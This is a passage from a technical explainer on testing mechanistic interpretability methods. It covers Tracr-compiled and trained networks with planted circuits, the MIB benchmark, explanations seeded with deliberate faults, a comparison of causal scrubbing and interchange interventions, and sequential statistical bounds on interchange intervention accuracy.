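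Divergence can be harmless, for example when later weights cancel it out. But it can also produce the expected answer in the wrong way. In one of their examples, a network answers "A" if any of three ReLU units is active. Natural A inputs activate only the first or second unit, and B inputs activate none. A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the average difference between the two classes. For one of the B inputs, this sets the units to (0, 0, 0.5). The network answers "A" as intended, but through a unit that no natural input activates.

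Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS training. The penalty grows with the distance between the swapped activation and the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a language model based on Llama, giving this penalty a small weight lowered divergence without reducing IIA. On an artificial task, they trained some maps only to produce the predicted outputs and others only to minimise a version of the penalty. Their measure of divergence was 0.032 for the first kind and 0.007 for the second, and IIA was above 99% for both. In our plane, natural problems without a carry are at (−0.5, 0), so the penalty would discourage moving a problem to (−0.5, −2).

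The researchers caution that less divergence doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. A swapped activation can look natural overall because the model may produce similar activations for other inputs. For example, an activation that leads to a plural verb is normal after "the women" but not after "the woman". *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting such cases. To establish which swaps succeed for the wrong reason, it modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the test prompts.

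### What the removal test can miss

The drop to 98.8% is strong evidence that Llama doesn't need the two dimensions in layer 20, but it isn't proof. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later components can adjust after a removal and preserve part of the behaviour. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 Small suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting. If a researcher removes a component that promotes this token, the suppression weakens too, so the removed component looks less important than it was.

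*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured this in GPT-2 XL. After ten attention heads that retrieve the answer were removed, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 points of the difference in output scores between the right answer and a wrong one, about a fifth of the original difference. Even partial compensation can leave accuracy unchanged, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. Output scores would have been a more sensitive measure for Llama too. Removing the two dimensions lowered its accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points more than removing random ones did, while the random trials varied by about 0.13.

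Feucht and colleagues found that the same model had already combined the two numbers in simple sums by layer 18. If this also holds for two-digit problems, the model could have used a carry before layer 20, and removing it at that layer would no longer affect the answer. Sutter and colleagues point out that the model might also store a carry nonlinearly.

Other searches have not established a carry either. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes to follow addition through the layers of a related Llama model, but the paper says its results don't show that the model carries digits. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched for the carry in four-digit addition with a rotation-based method. On new problems, its swaps gave the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

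A method from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) could help rule out compensation in Llama. It removes a chosen set of components and then looks for others that have become more important. If later layers were making up for a lost carry, removing those components together with the two dimensions should make the model fail on problems that need a carry. The same doubt doesn't apply to the swaps that changed answers by 3 or 7, because they removed nothing.

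## Networks built with a known algorithm, used to check the tests

Tests of explanations are hard to check on a trained language model because nobody knows the right explanation for certain. Researchers often compare against a circuit that others found by hand, such as the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found that this circuit is an unreliable standard. Swapping the activations of a component in the circuit changed the model's answer only 2.8% of the time on average, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the activations of the first layer's MLP, which the circuit's discoverers did not study, changed the answer almost every time. So if a new method disagrees with the published circuit, either could be wrong.

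The alternative is to choose an algorithm first and then build a network that carries it out.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

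One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

1. Set is_x to 1 if the token is "x" and to 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

Tracr draws a graph of these operations and lists the values that each one can produce. It then builds an MLP or an attention head for each operation from ready-made parts, and arranges them in layers. Every variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream. For this program, the stream has 14 dimensions: twelve describe the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the fraction.

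| Position | Token | is_x, after the first MLP | Fraction, after the second attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1/2 |

At the last position, the attention head gives equal weight to all four tokens, so it computes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing and are there only because the two kinds of layer must alternate. A method that reports either as part of the circuit is wrong.

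### Training more natural networks

Lindner and colleagues say compiled models may not be realistic. Most of the models' weights and activations are zero, and their variables never share dimensions. A method could do well on them just by picking out the nonzero weights, which wouldn't help with a trained network.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to carry out Tracr's programs. They started with the swap training described in the first section, which teaches a network to respond to swaps as the algorithm does. That method swaps only the parts that represent a variable, so other parts can still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. One unit holds 3x + 2, two spare units hold x and −x, and the output adds all three. The output is correct for every input and after every swap of the first unit. But if x is 1 and we replace only the value in the unit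 holding x with its value from a run on x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8.

Their stricter version also swaps the spare parts and penalises the network if its output changes. They made 86 networks this way, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The weights look much more natural than those of compiled models. For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the KL divergence between the distribution of weights in one layer and that of an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the new one.

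It is less certain that the circuits are exactly right. In the 16 networks studied most closely, swapping one component outside the circuit usually changed no outputs and never changed more than 9% of them. But when all the outside components were replaced with their averages at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the unusual combination of activations. Even so, the outside components mattered more than the planted circuit implies.

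### Which methods found the planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues used these 16 networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically:

- ACDC works backwards from the output. It replaces what each connection carries with the value from another input, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes.
- Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. An edgewise version does the same for connections.
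- Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each activation. A refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradients over several steps.

They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true connection above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients did best, and the small difference between them could be chance. A random one of ACDC's 16 scores is higher than a random score from plain attribution patching about 91% of the time, and higher than one from subnetwork probing on components 74% of the time. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so the planted circuits helped to separate the methods.

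The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers built the networks. They found the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. Small gradients would put plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage they might not have in ordinary networks.

### Locating variables in language models

Later comparisons used language models that had learned their own algorithms. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses four such models and four tasks. One part scores methods for finding circuits, and another scores methods for finding a single variable. In the second, researchers submit a location and an alignment map, and for most tasks the score is IIA.

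For multiple-choice questions, the two variables are the position of the right answer and its letter, as in the PLOT experiment. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base, with the letter D, and second in the source, with the letter Q. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base, and swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Q.

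The table gives the IIA for the position variable on easy school science questions, averaged over layers and kinds of swap. The figure in brackets is for the best layer.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76% (88%) | 74% (84%) |
| Selected neurons | 63% (80%) | 69% (82%) |
| Selected principal components | 64% (81%) | 72% (83%) |
| Selected features of a sparse autoencoder | 54% (70%) | 55% (67%) |

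A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns these features without reference to any algorithm, and many researchers had hoped they would correspond to meaningful concepts. On this benchmark, they did worse than plain neurons. DAS did best, though in Llama's best layer its lead over neurons was only two points. DAS also trains its rotation to raise IIA, the measure the benchmark uses.

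Unlike the planted circuits, these variables have no independent right answer. The benchmark treats a high IIA as success, but earlier sections described maps that reached a high IIA on networks with random weights, and a carry digit that the model didn't need. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, nonlinear methods located variables substantially better. Some of that improvement may therefore come from what the maps can compute rather than from what the models store. *MIB* keeps a private test set, which for indirect object identification contains new names, but parasite features can work on new words too.

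### Explanations with a planted fault

Another approach is to put a deliberate error in the explanation while leaving the system unchanged, or to add something to the system that the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues did this in the six small test cases mentioned in the section on 2-SAT.

In the case with a spurious mediator, the system computes both m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2 directly from x. In the faulty explanation, y is instead computed from m, as y = 1.5m + 0.5, which gives the right y for every x. The error shows up when m = 7, from a source with x = 3, is inserted into a base with x = 1, where y is 5. Under the explanation, y should become 11, but in the system it stays at 5.

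In the opposite case, which has a wrong causal direction, the system computes y from m, but the explanation claims that y comes directly from x.

A hidden confounder is an influence that the explanation omits. Here the explanation predicts the final numbers of predators and prey from their initial numbers. The system also contains a resource r, which multiplies the final number of prey by 1 + γr, where γ is a constant. If r stays at zero, the explanation looks perfect because this factor equals 1.

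They compute their own measure, the causal abstraction error, by setting variables to chosen values in both the explanation and the system, then averaging the differences between the results. In the full version, they also disturb the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

| Planted fault | IIA | Causal abstraction error, irrelevant parts left alone | Full causal abstraction error |
|---|---|---|---|
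| Hidden confounder | missed | missed | noticed |
| Hidden backup path | missed | missed | noticed |
| Wrong intermediate value | missed | noticed | noticed |
| Spurious mediator | noticed | noticed | noticed |
| Wrong only in states that no input produces | noticed | noticed | noticed |
| Wrong causal direction | missed | noticed | noticed |

The result in the third row comes from choosing the values instead of copying them from another input. The system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then (2/3)m + 3. Copying m from another input gives the same output in both, because each uses the m it computed for that input. Setting m to 6 in both gives 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation.

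Two of the results for IIA are puzzling. An ordinary swap of m should reveal the wrong causal direction, because with the numbers above, y becomes 11 in the system but stays at 5 in the explanation. Ordinary swaps should also miss a fault in states that no input produces, because they only copy values from real inputs. The version of IIA in this study must therefore differ from IIA with ordinary swaps, which by this reasoning would also detect two of the six faults, but not the same two.

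The evidence about disturbing irrelevant parts comes mostly from the first two rows. Only two of the ten larger simulated systems in the study, a logic circuit and a gene network, had any parts that the explanation left out.

### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail another

Tests can give different results for the same hypothesis even without a planted fault. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions check only the output, while locally consistent abstraction compares intermediate states one step at a time, like the component equivalence axiom in the section on 2-SAT.

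Consider a network that adds two numbers, x1 and x2. Its first two units each hold the sum, and the output is their average. A third unit is always 0 and affects nothing. Here are three hypotheses about it, all of which give the right output for every input:

- **One copy:** the first unit holds the sum and produces the output, and the other units are irrelevant.
- **Extra step:** the first two units hold the sum and the output averages them, while the third unit holds the product of x1 and x2.
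- **Stored inputs:** the first two units each store both numbers, and the output adds x1 from the first unit to x2 from the second.

| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Locally consistent abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | fails | fails | passes |
| Extra step | passes | passes | fails |
| Stored inputs | passes | fails | fails |

The one-copy hypothesis passes the local test because on ordinary inputs the first unit and the output both equal the sum. It fails when the first unit's value on the base input (1, 2) is replaced with its value on the source input (5, 10). The hypothesis predicts an output of 15, but the network gives (15 + 3)/2 = 9. Causal scrubbing also exposes the mistake, because it replaces the value of the supposedly irrelevant second unit with one from a random input.

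The extra step passes both tests of the output because the third unit does not affect the output. It fails the local test because nobody can recover a product from a unit that is always 0.

The hypothesis that a unit stores the whole input passes causal scrubbing because scrubbing can only replace the unit's activation with one from an identical input, which changes nothing. An interchange intervention does change the variable. With the same base and source, the hypothesis predicts 5 + 2 = 7, but the network again gives 9.

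Requiring a hypothesis to pass all three tests would rule out all three mistakes. Whether that is too strict depends on the purpose. Researchers can ignore the second copy of the sum if they only want to predict the network's answers on ordinary inputs, but not if they want to change those answers.

### How many interventions a claim needs

In most of the simulated systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to notice the fault. The number needed depends on how rare the fault is, not on the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues used Tracr to compile transformers that rank the items in a list, and paired them with an explanation that is wrong only when the first item is the smallest. In a list of ten, this happens one time in ten, and by their formula about 25 interventions give a 95% chance of noticing it. A fault that affects one input in a thousand would take about 3,000.

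Researchers also want a lower bound on the true IIA, given the swaps they have tried. The confidence limits used for the 2-SAT axioms provide one if the number of samples is fixed in advance. In practice, people watch the score as it comes in and may stop when it looks good, which favours lucky results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical bounds that remain valid however often researchers check the score and whenever they stop.

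With a fixed number n of swaps, a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true score within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and δ = 5%, that is 4.3 percentage points. To allow for looking after every swap, one can divide the 5% among all possible stopping points and give the n-th a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ. The margin after 1,000 swaps then grows to 9.5 points.

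A second method is based on betting and needs far fewer swaps when the results vary little. Suppose we want to show that the true IIA is above 90%. We start with a capital of 1 and bet against the claim that it is exactly 90%. Each swap scores B = 1 if the network matches the algorithm and B = 0 if it doesn't, and we multiply the capital by

1 + λ(B − 0.9),

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a match multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.55. If the true IIA were 90% or lower, the bet would be fair or unfavourable, and the chance of the capital ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. So once it reaches 20, we can claim an IIA above 90% with 95% confidence. This takes 62 matches in a row, and each mismatch adds about 12 more. With a number fixed in advance, 29 matches out of 29 would be enough, so the freedom to stop at any time has a price.

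Asiaee's version adjusts the size of the bet as results come in. One experiment used it to test a compressed version of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The measured IIA was 98.4%. Confirming that the true IIA was at least 90% took 93 swaps with betting and 1,219 with the simpler method. Confirming that it was at least 95% took 342 and 9,849 swaps, respectively.

These figures apply only to the swaps the researcher chose to sample. In that experiment, each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped; at 50%, the same compressed network scored only 56%. Asiaee also points out that a narrow margin doesn't show whether the explanation is right. These methods would soon confirm a score above 90% for the false carry digit in Llama too.

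### From planted algorithms to learned ones

Success on planted algorithms does not reliably carry over to networks that learned their own. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks won't give faithful results on large models either. The circuit-finding part of *MIB* casts doubt on even this claim. It scored the same methods on a planted circuit for indirect object identification and on language models that had learned the task. For the language models, it measured how far circuits of various sizes departed from the full model's behaviour, with 0 as the best score.

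| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, distance from the model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching each connection did worse than random scores on the planted circuit but best on GPT-2. Information flow routes, a method that compares vectors without intervening, did about as well as attribution patching on the planted circuit but much worse on GPT-2. Plain attribution patching did badly in the earlier comparison but quite well here, so rankings can also differ between planted networks.

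The contrast may overstate the problem, because the two columns measure different things and patching used fewer examples, since it is slow. But only the planted circuit has a known right answer. On GPT-2, a circuit can score well by reproducing the model's behaviour even if the model normally relies on other components.

Planted networks are also simpler than language models. Each of Gupta's networks carries out a single algorithm, using attention heads and MLPs that the researchers chose in advance. A language model uses the same components for many tasks and may have several mechanisms for one task. A test that accepts a wrong explanation of a planted network is shown to be fallible, but one that rejects every wrong explanation there may still accept one when a network uses a mechanism that researchers haven't planted.
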